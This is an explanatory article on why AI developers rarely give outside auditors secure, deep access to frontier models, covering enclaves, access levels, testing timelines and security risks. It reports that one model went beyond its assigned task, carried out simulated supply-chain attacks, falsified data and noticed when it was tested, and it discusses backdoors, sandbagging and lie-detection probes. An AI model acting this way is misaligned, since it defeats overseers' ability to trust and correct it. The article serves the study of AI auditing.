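# Why AI developers rarely deploy the secure auditing infrastructure that already exists

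## What auditors need to see, and how secrets can be protected

In a third-party audit of an AI system, an outside organisation examines the system or its developer to check the developer's claims or its compliance with a standard. Evaluators, the outside organisations and individuals who test models, often supply part of the evidence. They might ask a model to help with a cyberattack and record how far it gets. An audit can also cover company records, security practices and interviews with staff. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), developers increasingly cite outside tests when arguing that a new model is safe enough to release, though evaluators still get inconsistent access and have days rather than weeks for the work.

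Much of what auditors want to examine is confidential. Secure auditing infrastructure means the technical and procedural arrangements that let an auditor examine confidential material without either side exposing more than it agreed to. Examples include confidentiality agreements and chips that encrypt their own memory. Researchers and companies have tried several such arrangements on AI systems, some successfully. Yet most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing*. When developers do give more access, they usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see.

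### Secrets on both sides

A developer's most valuable secret is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the safeguards the developer built around it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, and lists other information a developer has reason to hide. Competitors could reuse the model's architecture and training methods. The training data may include users' private material, or text and images that could expose the developer to copyright lawsuits. A description of the safeguards would help anyone trying to get around them.

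To find the most that a model can do, evaluators need a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. They also need to know that the version they test is the one customers get, since a developer could otherwise submit a well-behaved model and sell a different one. Knowing what is in the training data helps them interpret results, even when they aren't auditing the data itself. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing diagrams. This is less impressive if you know that programmers have posted TikZ drawings of many animals online, and that the model may have trained on them.

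Evaluators also have secrets to protect, chiefly their test questions. Once a question enters a model's training data, the model can answer it from memory, and the score stops measuring ability. Xu and colleagues (2024), cited in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), found strong evidence of such leaks for roughly half of the 31 models they tested. Leaks can be accidental. An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's ordinary interface sends every question to the developer's servers in readable form and must trust the developer not to store it. Because of this risk, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, ran OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set. Leaked questions about weapons or hacking may also expose dangerous information.

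Testing methods can also need protection. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in certain cars detected official tests from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and let the emission controls underperform the rest of the time. An AI developer could cheat more easily than Volkswagen did, since it usually knows about every test and controls the system throughout.

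Mutual privacy means protecting the developer's secrets from the evaluator and the evaluator's secrets from the developer. Bucknall and colleagues define a privacy problem as existing when either party requires something from the other that the other wants to keep private. The problem is mutual when this is true of both parties.

It may seem odd that R_M should contain anything, because a developer has no need to read the test questions. What it does need is assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits and looking after whatever it has received. The obvious way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluator work, and anyone who watches will see the questions. So one side ends up carrying the risk. Either the developer sends out its model or the evaluator sends in its test, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*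 puts it. (OpenMined is a non-profit organisation that writes privacy software, of which PySyft is the best known.)

Some people doubt that evaluators should keep secrets from developers. In 2023 Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic wrote about an audit of one of the company's models by ARC, the group now called METR. When they read the final report, they realised that they could have helped ARC find more if they had known how it was doing the audit. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to probe their own models. They answer that deeper access would give evaluators most of the same benefit and leave them independent, though they would have to rediscover some things the developer already knew. That seems right, but it means that an evaluator who declines the developer's help has to see more of the developer's secrets.

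### Degrees of access

Auditors with black-box access to a model can only send inputs and observe outputs. Those with white-box access can inspect or compute on all of its weights and internal values. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues, 2024) argues that white-box access lets auditors attack the model more effectively, interpret its behaviour more closely and train it further. For example, an evaluator looking for a prompt that defeats the safeguards has to try one wording after another with black-box access, but with white-box access can calculate which changes to the wording will bring the model closer to complying. The paper also describes outside-the-box access, which covers documents, code, data and the developer's own test results.

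Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access. The auditor sees some internal values, such as logits (the raw scores a model gives to each possible next word). People do not use these labels consistently. Brundage and colleagues, for example, count logits and a model's written reasoning as grey-box in their glossary but include both in an audit level they describe as black-box.

Deeper access is riskier for the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits need at least black-box access, and that each stronger form brings the auditor closer to rebuilding the system from scratch. Carlini and colleagues (2024) showed that even logits let an outsider work out the hidden dimension of a commercial model, a detail of its internal structure that the developer had not published.

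### Four ways to protect a secret

The oldest method is on-site inspection under a confidentiality agreement. When one company considers buying another, a small "clean team" may read the target's contracts in a closed room and report only its conclusions to the buyer's managers. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to work the same way, at the developer's offices or on monitored laptops that the developer issues. This needs no new technology, but a leak can be punished under the agreement only after it happens, and an evaluator who runs tests on the developer's machines has no technical way to keep the questions secret from the developer. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, add that lengthy legal agreements and secure rooms are hard to provide for more than a few studies.

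A controlled remote interface keeps confidential material on the owner's server and lets researchers send questions to it. Beers and Toner describe how the French video platform Dailymotion used one in 2023, with software from OpenMined. Dailymotion loaded data about its recommendations onto a server and gave outside researchers a fake version for writing and testing their code. The researchers then submitted the real code and explained that they wanted to learn whether Dailymotion's algorithm promoted sexually suggestive videos more than others. Dailymotion read and approved the proposal, then ran the code. The results showed that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote those videos. The researchers never saw the data, and the company avoided a long legal review. But Dailymotion saw everything the researchers did and could have refused any question it disliked.

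A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-protected environment whose memory the machine's operator is not meant to be able to read. Confidential computing uses enclaves to protect data during processing. Trask and colleagues explain the idea with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their bank balances. (The computer scientist Andrew Yao posed the puzzle in 1982, according to the forum post *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*.) One millionaire starts an enclave and loads a short program that accepts two balances, reports whose is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both millionaires read the program and use the chip to verify that it is running only this program before they send their encrypted balances.

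The chip's confirmation is a remote attestation, a signed report that lets someone elsewhere check which software an enclave is running. The chip derives its signing key from unique secret numbers that the manufacturer put into it. The manufacturer also publishes certificates so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The report contains a fingerprint of the software, which would change if anyone altered the program, and a fresh number supplied by the user, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The fingerprint alone shows only that some fixed program is running. If the software has a reproducible build, meaning that anyone can rebuild it bit for bit from its published source, the millionaires can match the fingerprint to code they have read.

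In an audit, the weights and the test questions take the place of the two balances, and the test score takes the place of the answer. This is called a double-blind evaluation because neither side sees what the other put in. It is harder than the millionaires' case because the developer's code for running the model may also be a trade secret that the evaluator cannot read in full. Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, since the lowest layers of software on the chip are closed. Trask and colleagues say that a cloud provider and a chip maker would have to collude to break the protection, but they acknowledge that a flaw in any layer of the software could undermine it.

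A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement about secret data is true, and it reveals nothing else about the data. It relies on mathematics, whereas an enclave relies on a chip. Suppose a woman has a red ball and a green ball and wants to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ, without telling him which is which. The friend puts the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. She then says whether he swapped them. If she couldn't see a difference, she would be right half the time, so she would get twenty answers right in a row only about once in a million attempts (1 in 2^20). Twenty correct answers therefore convince the friend that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

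In an audit, the developer could publish a fingerprint of its weights and later prove that the model with that fingerprint reached a certain score. The evaluator would know that the score is genuine without learning anything about the weights. Bucknall and colleagues point out that two 2024 proposals of this kind, by South and colleagues and by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, assume that the developer can see the whole audit. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work that would let the operator of an interface prove that it was not recording an evaluator's questions.

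In the designs proposed so far for AI audits, only the enclave hides the evaluator's questions from the developer by technical means. Bucknall and colleagues mention an alternative that requires no new technology, in which a neutral intermediary sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. Developers would have to give up some control over the process, and both sides would have to agree on someone to trust.

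### What "feasible" can mean

Proposals to use secure hardware for AI predate all of the trials. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) recommended that industry and academia develop security features for AI accelerators, the specialised chips on which large models run, or at least agree on good practice for using enclaves in machine learning. The main obstacle, at least for small models, was that enclaves existed only on general-purpose chips, and adding them to specialised ones would take fresh investment with every new design. Speed was a smaller problem. In one demonstration the paper cites, training a small neural network took 12.9 minutes for each pass through the data inside an enclave and 12.3 minutes outside it, with accuracy falling from 92.4% to 90.8%.

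Part of that obstacle has since gone. Nvidia's H100, a processor that companies use for large AI models, has an enclave, which OpenMined tested in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Another warning in the 2020 report has held up better. Brundage, Avin and colleagues wrote that having a way to check developers' claims does not ensure that anyone will demand the check.

Writers on the subject call secure auditing feasible or infeasible without always saying what they mean, and at least four meanings are in play:

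- Shown on a small model. Somebody has run the method from start to finish, with a model and data that were worth little as secrets. The 2024 enclave trial was of this kind: it used GPT-2, a public model from 2019.
- Tried once with real secrets. Two organisations with something to lose have entrusted it to the method. Trask and colleagues report what they believe to be the first such use of an enclave, with a proprietary Google model and unpublished test questions.
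- Usable routinely at frontier scale. The method works on the largest current models, in the time that an audit allows, and without its inventors having to attend.
- Worth its cost to the developer. What the developer gains, whether customers, insurance or a regulator's approval, outweighs the staff time, the delay and the remaining risk of exposure.

The implementation gap is the difference between what a method can do, in one of these senses, and what developers use in ordinary audits. How to interpret the gap depends on which sense is meant. If a method has worked only on a small model, its absence from ordinary audits is weak evidence about developers' willingness to use it, because it may not be ready to use. If developers could use it routinely at frontier scale and still don't, the reason must be cost, incentives or a preference for not being examined. Whether a method is worth its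 cost can change suddenly without any technical progress, for example if a large customer or a legislature begins to insist on it.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes running language models inside enclaves as "becoming operationally feasible", citing commercial services and research systems that protect users' prompts and developers' weights. These examples are evidence about routine use of the hardware, but they don't yet show that an auditor could use it to examine a leading model in depth.

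### Whether secrecy still justifies refusal

Beers and Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argue that the technical question is largely settled. Privacy-enhancing technologies have matured, they write, and the owners of AI models can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for keeping outside researchers away. They conclude that policymakers should use the law to protect researchers from reprisals and to require access in important cases where a company would rather refuse.

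Their argument may be right, but it rests on two cases. The Dailymotion study used a video platform's data, and the 2024 enclave trial used a public model and public biology questions, so no secrets were at risk. They concede that the largest models will need "significant engineering work", but hold that the foundational research problems are solved. OpenMined, whose software both cases used, names their centre among the early funders and supporters of PySyft.

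Brundage and colleagues were more cautious in January 2026. They proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a scale of how much confidence an audit can support, and said that the two highest are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". The table gives their estimates, though they describe the costs as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Access to the AI system | Readiness, as of January 2026 | Rough cost |
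|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box, several versions of the model | Achievable now | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box, with samples of training logs | Early to mid-2026, given investment in protecting intellectual property and in standard methods | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box, all models | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 with significant investment soon | Several million dollars a year |
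| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Weights, training data and tamper-evident logs | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 with significant investment soon | Several million dollars a year |

An auditor at AAL-1 takes most of the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, the auditor can catch negligence and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined. An AAL-3 audit should expose most concealment. An AAL-4 audit should expose deliberate deception by a well-resourced company, reliably enough that rival states could base a treaty on the findings.

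The two positions conflict less than their wording suggests. Beers and Toner discuss whether a developer can let an outsider run a particular study without giving away its secrets, while Brundage and colleagues discuss whether an outsider can watch a whole company for years and rule out that it is hiding something. An enclave solves only part of this second problem, because it can show which program processed the data put into it but not that the company has no other model in another building. At AAL-4, auditors would need inspections at short notice, records of how the company uses all of its computing power, and hardware that can attest to its own state.

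They do disagree about how much a demonstration proves. Beers and Toner's claim depends heavily on the word "conclusive." Their two cases are good evidence against a developer's claim that nobody could examine a model without exposing it, but much weaker evidence against the claim that no tested system exists for the developer's newest model and that building one would take engineers away from a release. Brundage and colleagues take the second view of OpenMined's software, noting that it had run only on small, non-production systems. That was accurate in January 2026, before the trial with Google's model.

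Brundage and colleagues' caution concerns only the top half of the scale, so it gives developers no general excuse either. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of frontier AI (general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. For AAL-2, an auditor needs some internal values from the model, along with safety documents, records of decisions and interviews with staff. A clean room and a confidentiality agreement could protect most of that material today. Brundage and colleagues say the missing piece is investment in protocols and common methods rather than a new kind of chip.

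## What outside evaluators receive in pre-release testing

Several developers let a few outside organisations test a major model before its release. These tests are the closest thing the industry has to routine auditing, so if developers regularly used secure auditing infrastructure, they would use it here.

Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside evaluators' access as of December 2025, using published reports and, where there were none, their own experience. Most evaluators had the same access as any customer. A few could query a model before its release, rarely more than a few weeks ahead. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had the deepest access, along with two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research. Apollo mainly tests whether models deceive people.

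Even these four had limited access. Brundage and colleagues knew of evaluators testing models through a remote interface, reading some unpublished documents, using versions of a model without refusal training, holding one interview with a member of staff, and receiving private assurances from the company about particular claims. Some evaluators also saw a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, though sometimes only as a fixed set of examples. Evaluators rarely if ever saw training data or a model's internal numerical values.

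The developer has the stronger position in the private negotiations over each test, because an evaluator who upsets it may not get to test the next model. Companies also often decline to promise that they won't train on the evaluator's questions. An evaluator would struggle to check such a promise, but a company could make it with one sentence in the contract, without an enclave or cryptography.

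Evaluators also lose time to ordinary technical problems. Some developers tightly cap the number of queries. When their servers are busy, some switch to a weaker or compressed version of the model without telling anyone. Some update the model halfway through a test, which invalidates the earlier results. After the test, the developer may change the model again without inviting the evaluators back. The stampr-AI project checks developers' interfaces for signs that the model behind them has changed, but Brundage and colleagues describe this kind of monitoring as at an early stage.

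There are exceptions. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage their users. METR saw the company's methods, test results and descriptions of safeguards, and Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first audits to reach AAL-1. In another review, METR read a safety document unredacted and could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Both reviews relied on trust and confidentiality and used no special hardware.

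### Tests of 2026 models

Developers report outside tests in system cards, the documents they publish alongside a new model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 has separate sections on hacking tests by Irregular, a security company, and by the two government institutes, and another on Apollo's tests for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that METR's testing was consistent with the company's own conclusion that Mythos 5 was well below Anthropic's human engineers at AI research. Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments but doesn't name the assessors. They found Meta, Mistral and xAI less consistent in using outside testers, and they knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release.

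The tests have been short. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a post by the blogger miclchen, collects the published dates. The UK institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in September 2025. It had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 that November and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. These are three releases from one company, so they don't establish an industry trend. But all three periods were much shorter than the 20 business days considered appropriate for most evaluations in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

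Short testing periods leave evaluators no time to check fixes. OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK institute could not test the final configuration itself. Repeating a test on a corrected model would disclose hardly any more about the model than the first test did. Retesting requires a few more days or a working copy of the launch version.

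Evaluators can also lose access from one model to the next. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. People familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that the decision had caused concern inside the institute and the British government. No law required Anthropic to agree, and its earlier cooperation had not given the institute a right to test the next model.

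Outside testing can still turn up serious problems. The UK institute tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the model sometimes went beyond its assigned task, even when the instructions stated the limits. In some cases it carried out simulated supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software the victim relies on. Futurum Group also reports that Apollo found Astra falsified data much less often than OpenAI's earlier Sol model but was substantially more likely to recognise, in its written reasoning, that it was being tested. A model that notices a test may behave better than it would with customers, so evaluators can better judge a good result if they can read the model's reasoning.

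### Three levels of access

The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box describe only what an evaluator can do with the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* also considers what the developer tells the evaluator and how much time the evaluator has, and combines all three factors into access levels AL1 to AL3. These differ from the AALs, which measure how much confidence a finished audit can support.

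| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it before release, with or without filters and refusal training; read its chain of thought; query versions saved during training | The standing instructions given to the model; topics in and missing from the training data; the safeguards and how well they perform; brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
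| AL2 | Also train it further on the evaluator's data; see log-probabilities and the filters' responses; change how it selects words | Also tool configurations, sampling settings and detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Also read and change activations; compute gradients; choose what further training rewards; inspect the filters directly | Also full internal test reports, a breakdown of the training data, and rules on staff access | More than 20 business days |

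At AL1, an evaluator can find obvious weaknesses and can often distinguish a model that can't do something from one that refuses to. AL2 makes measurements more precise, partly through log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only repeat the question needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once, because 0.999^3000 is about 0.05. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can feed in the dangerous answer, add up the values for its words and get its probability from a single run. This works only for wordings that the evaluator thinks to check. AL2 also lets the evaluator train the model further, which shows what the model could do if someone trained away its caution.

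AL3 adds activations and gradients. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while processing text. A gradient measures how much a result would change if one of those numbers, or part of the input, changed slightly. With both, evaluators can look for behaviour that prompts may never bring out, such as a backdoor, which stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. The paper argues that documents can't replace this kind of access, because someone who has the entire training set but can only query the model would still find many backdoors very hard to detect.

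Most parts of AL2 have precedents. By 2023, OpenAI had given outsiders log-probabilities and let them train its models on their own data. OpenAI and Anthropic have also shown the two government institutes their filters' scores, details of how the safeguards work and lists of known weaknesses. The paper therefore considers AL2 "clearly within reach". As of January 2026, however, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, and no company appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days. In February 2026, the UK institute had three days with Claude Opus 4.6, which is less than even AL1 requires.

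### What deeper access finds

Casper and colleagues' 2024 case for white-box access also rests on the weaknesses of black-box tests. Black-box evaluators can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and they choose them based on what they already suspect. Explanations based on inputs and outputs alone may also identify the wrong cause of a behaviour. Much of the later evidence comes from open models, whose weights anyone can download. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* reports that tampering with these models' activations or weights has uncovered dangerous capabilities that prompting missed entirely. Developers of closed models could reply that nobody has shown the same for theirs, but outside evaluators would need their permission to run the experiment.

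An auditing game that Marks and colleagues published in 2025 offers a more direct comparison. Teams looked for an objective hidden in a language model. Those with access to the weights and the training data found it, while a team that could only query the model did not. Because the successful teams had both kinds of access, the result doesn't show how much the weights contributed. A developer could let auditors search its training data without giving them access to the weights.

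*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured the effect of each resource separately. The researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. Each probe received some information about a model and had to produce a finding the researchers could check. They varied how far into the model the probe could see, how many queries it had and how large the probe was (their measure of computing power), and ran every combination 64 times.

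In one task, the probes had to measure how differently a model treated two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that answer yes or no, on artificial data. The fairness gap of a classifier is

gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|.

Each probe received between 4 and 100 queries with the classifier's answers and estimated this gap. For all but the smallest probes, adding queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Making the probe larger reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and giving it deeper access to the classifier reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the classifier's outputs, and the auditor's main problem is having too few of them to average.

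In a second task, the developer cheats: when the auditor asks for the model's answer to one input, the developer secretly returns its answer to another. Goyal and colleagues built 1,500 more small classifiers and made the deception hard to spot by choosing a similar input on which the classifier gave the opposite answer with similar confidence. They scored the probes by the chance that a probe would rate a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

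Black-box access gave the auditor no information about this kind of cheating. Probes given only the classifier's answers scored about 0.5, regardless of their size or number of queries. Access to the raw score behind each yes-or-no answer added 0.08 on average. The internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Together, these gains brought the average score to only about 0.69, so even a probe with access to every layer made many mistakes.

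The third task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The probes had to detect when a model was following instructions to lie. Adding the internal layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 example conversations and no internal layers, 0.92 with 100 conversations and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and one layer.

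The lie detectors did much worse on other kinds of lies. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, in which a model under pressure gives a different answer than it normally would, some detectors did no better than chance. More access or more training data sometimes lowered the score further, perhaps because the probes had been fitted too closely to one kind of lie. Goyal and colleagues also cite work by Parrack and colleagues in which white-box lie detectors only slightly outperformed black-box ones.

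These experiments suggest that the access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. Withholding weights from a fairness auditor does little harm if the developer allows plenty of queries, so tight query limits are a more serious restriction than they look. Refusing all internal access matters far more when the auditor has to consider that the developer may be cheating. The experiments don't show how much an auditor would gain from access to a frontier model's internals, because two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each and the third used lies that a model was instructed to tell.

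### The security case for restriction

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives the fullest account of what developers risk. It comes from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, and draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including evaluators and AI company staff. Google supported the project, though the report carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily Google's. The report covers only closed models, and only access for evaluation companies and independent researchers, not regulators.

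Hurel and colleagues describe seven categories of risk:

- Model theft: someone copies the weights, or trains another model to imitate this one from its answers.
- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about the training methods to build a similar model.
- Model manipulation: someone alters the model itself, for example by planting a backdoor.
- Jailbreaks: someone finds inputs that get around the safeguards.
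- Accidental exposure: someone leaks confidential material by mistake.
- Credential compromise: an attacker steals an evaluator's login.
- Access persistence: an account still works after the evaluation has ended, and someone exploits it.

The report treats weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome of these failures, and rates it alongside them in a matrix. The report's summary mentions six types of access, but the matrix has eight. A high rating means the attack would be much harder without that type of access.

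| Type of access | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Jailbreaks | Theft, weaponisation, credentials, persistence | Reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| Reading its internals | Theft, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreaks, weaponisation, credentials | None |
| Changing its internals | Manipulation, jailbreaks, weaponisation, persistence | Theft, accidental exposure, credentials | None |
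| Configuration | None | Jailbreaks, accidental exposure, credentials, persistence | Manipulation |
| Training data | Reconstruction, accidental exposure | Manipulation, weaponisation, credentials | Jailbreaks |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreaks, credentials | Manipulation, weaponisation |
| Connected tools and systems | Persistence | Jailbreaks | None |
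| Computing infrastructure | Credentials, persistence | Theft, manipulation, weaponisation, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreaks |

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that their examples don't necessarily involve evaluators. Most of them don't. OpenAI suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek of copying its models through the ordinary interface, and the former Google engineer charged with theft was an insider. The closest case is Meta's LLaMA model. Meta distributed it, including the weights, to approved researchers in February 2023 with little to stop them passing it on, and it soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. That is a good reason not to send weights to evaluators, but it is little evidence of the risk from evaluators who work on the developer's servers.

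The report proposes technical, procedural and contractual controls. The developer can guard against theft by keeping weights in enclaves or in systems that don't allow downloads, logging each session and screening the evaluator's staff. It can guard against reconstruction by limiting each interface to one defined task and watching for suspicious query patterns. Evaluators looking for jailbreaks would work within fixed periods and agree on how to disclose what they find. Security training and data-loss software reduce accidental exposure, hardware keys protect logins, and accounts that expire automatically limit how long access lasts. To address weaponisation, the report recommends vetting evaluators and requiring them to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within an agreed number of hours.

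Logging sessions and reviewing queries would expose the evaluator's test questions. Hurel and colleagues' table of controls also has no entry for model manipulation, although they consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access. The nearest measure, listed under jailbreaks, is to run any further training in an isolated environment.

This matters for AL2, which includes further training. *Expanding External Access* considers AL2 unlikely to pose significant security risks, whereas the RUSI matrix classes further training as changing the internals. The two assessments are compatible if the evaluator trains a separate copy that the developer later deletes, because changes to that copy can't reach customers. The copy might still help with dangerous work while it exists, so the developer would have to control who can use it.

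### White-box tests without the weights

Evaluators don't need a copy of the weights to run most white-box tests. They need the results of computations on the weights, and the developer's own servers can produce those. Combining the safeguards in the two reports with the method Dailymotion used for its data, a controlled interface might work like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a list of permitted operations. One might return activations for a given prompt, and another might compute which changes to a prompt would weaken the model's refusal.
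2. The evaluator writes and tests the analysis on an open model of similar design.
3. The developer puts a fixed copy of the closed model on separate servers and creates accounts that can use only the permitted operations and expire on an agreed date.
4. The evaluator submits prompts and analysis code. The servers run the code next to the model, so the weights and most of the internal values never leave.
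5. The interface checks the size and type of each result and releases only what the agreement allows, such as a score or a short summary of the activations.
6. The system records each operation. At the end, the developer deletes any copies that the evaluator trained and closes the accounts.

The results that step 5 lets through determine what could leak. Gradients are the most revealing. In a model that only multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, the gradient with respect to the inputs is the list of weights, so a single query reveals the whole model. Large language models are far more complicated, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* cites research in which attackers used gradients or other outputs to recover parts of a model, and in some cases its weights. Activations also reveal parts of the design, such as a layer's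 width (the number of values in it), which developers often keep secret.

Giving evaluators summaries of the activations would reduce the leak. Goyal and colleagues averaged each layer's activations over the model's reply and compressed them to 256 numbers, so that small probes could use them. Their lie detectors still worked well on the kind of lie they were trained on. If a developer compressed activations this way before releasing them, the evaluator would not learn the width of the layer. Limiting the amount of data released also helps. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. At 256 two-byte numbers per query, sending out that much data would take more than 270 million queries. A thief could use fewer queries by compressing the weights or by training another model to imitate the answers, but customers can already try imitation through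 the ordinary product.

These restrictions put evaluators at a disadvantage. Someone exploring an unfamiliar model may not know in advance which layer or operation will matter, and a fixed summary may discard the information they need. A developer that reads the analysis code before running it also learns the evaluator's methods. An enclave could hide the code and the questions, but it would require more complicated engineering.

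The evaluator must also trust that the server is running the real model. In Goyal and colleagues' manipulation test, the developer swapped the input but returned the substitute's real activations, so there was a mismatch for the probe to detect. A developer that controlled the whole interface could fake the activations too. That would take more effort than faking a yes-or-no answer, but the interface alone can't rule it out.

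### Which refusals the risks justify

Developers have good reason not to send their weights to an evaluator's computers, because a leak would be permanent and most tests don't require sending them. They can also reasonably refuse to share copies of the training data, let outsiders alter a model that customers are using, or release unlimited gradients. In each case the developer can offer a safer alternative, such as searches of the training data on its own servers or a separate copy of the model for further training, and a refusal is harder to defend if it doesn't.

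Security is a weak reason to withhold most AL1 and AL2 access. Developers have already given outsiders chains of thought, log-probabilities and models without refusal training, and have let them train models further. Models without refusal training carry a risk of misuse, but vetting, isolated servers and expiring accounts address it, and the developers who have shared such models evidently found the risk acceptable. Higher query limits and a promise not to train on test questions expose almost nothing, and a few more weeks of testing add little exposure compared with what customers can extract after launch. Longer tests take up staff time and may delay a release, which are legitimate concerns for a developer but not security risks.

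The RUSI matrix doesn't support a general refusal either. Hurel and colleagues rate every type of access as risky in some way, including the ordinary queries that developers sell to the public, and conclude that developers should match the protection to the risk. They make developers responsible for all the technical controls, so a developer that refuses access because those controls don't exist is citing work that it would have to do itself.

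White-box access through a controlled interface is the hardest case. When *Expanding External Access* appeared, nobody had tried it with an outside evaluator on a closed model, and a developer could fairly say that it doesn't yet know how much a given set of operations would leak. That uncertainty justifies starting with an older model, a few operations and strict limits on output, but not waiting for others to settle the question, since only the owner of a closed model can run the trial.

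## Two trials of evaluation inside a secure enclave

A controlled interface protects the developer's weights, but the developer can still read everything the evaluator submits. A secure enclave can hide the weights from the evaluator and the evaluator's submissions from the developer. OpenMined and its partners have tried this on language models twice, in 2024 with a public model and public questions, and in 2026 with a commercial Google model and unpublished questions.

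OpenMined had already worked on a simpler problem, in which outsiders ask questions about data that stays with its owner. The 2023 Dailymotion study was part of an initiative of the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups formed after the 2019 terrorist attack in New Zealand. OpenMined worked with Twitter and LinkedIn under the same initiative. In a separate demonstration with the research group EleutherAI, outside evaluators queried a non-public training dataset without getting access to the model or the sensitive data, according to OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*. Beers and Toner say that an enclave, unlike the Dailymotion method, lets evaluators put their own inputs to a model instead of relying on data the company already has, and keep those inputs hidden from the company.

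### A rehearsal with GPT-2

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the 2024 trial, which OpenMined ran with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The trial tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation and carry it out without handing each other their assets. It used GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's unreleased models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, in place of the institute's confidential tests.

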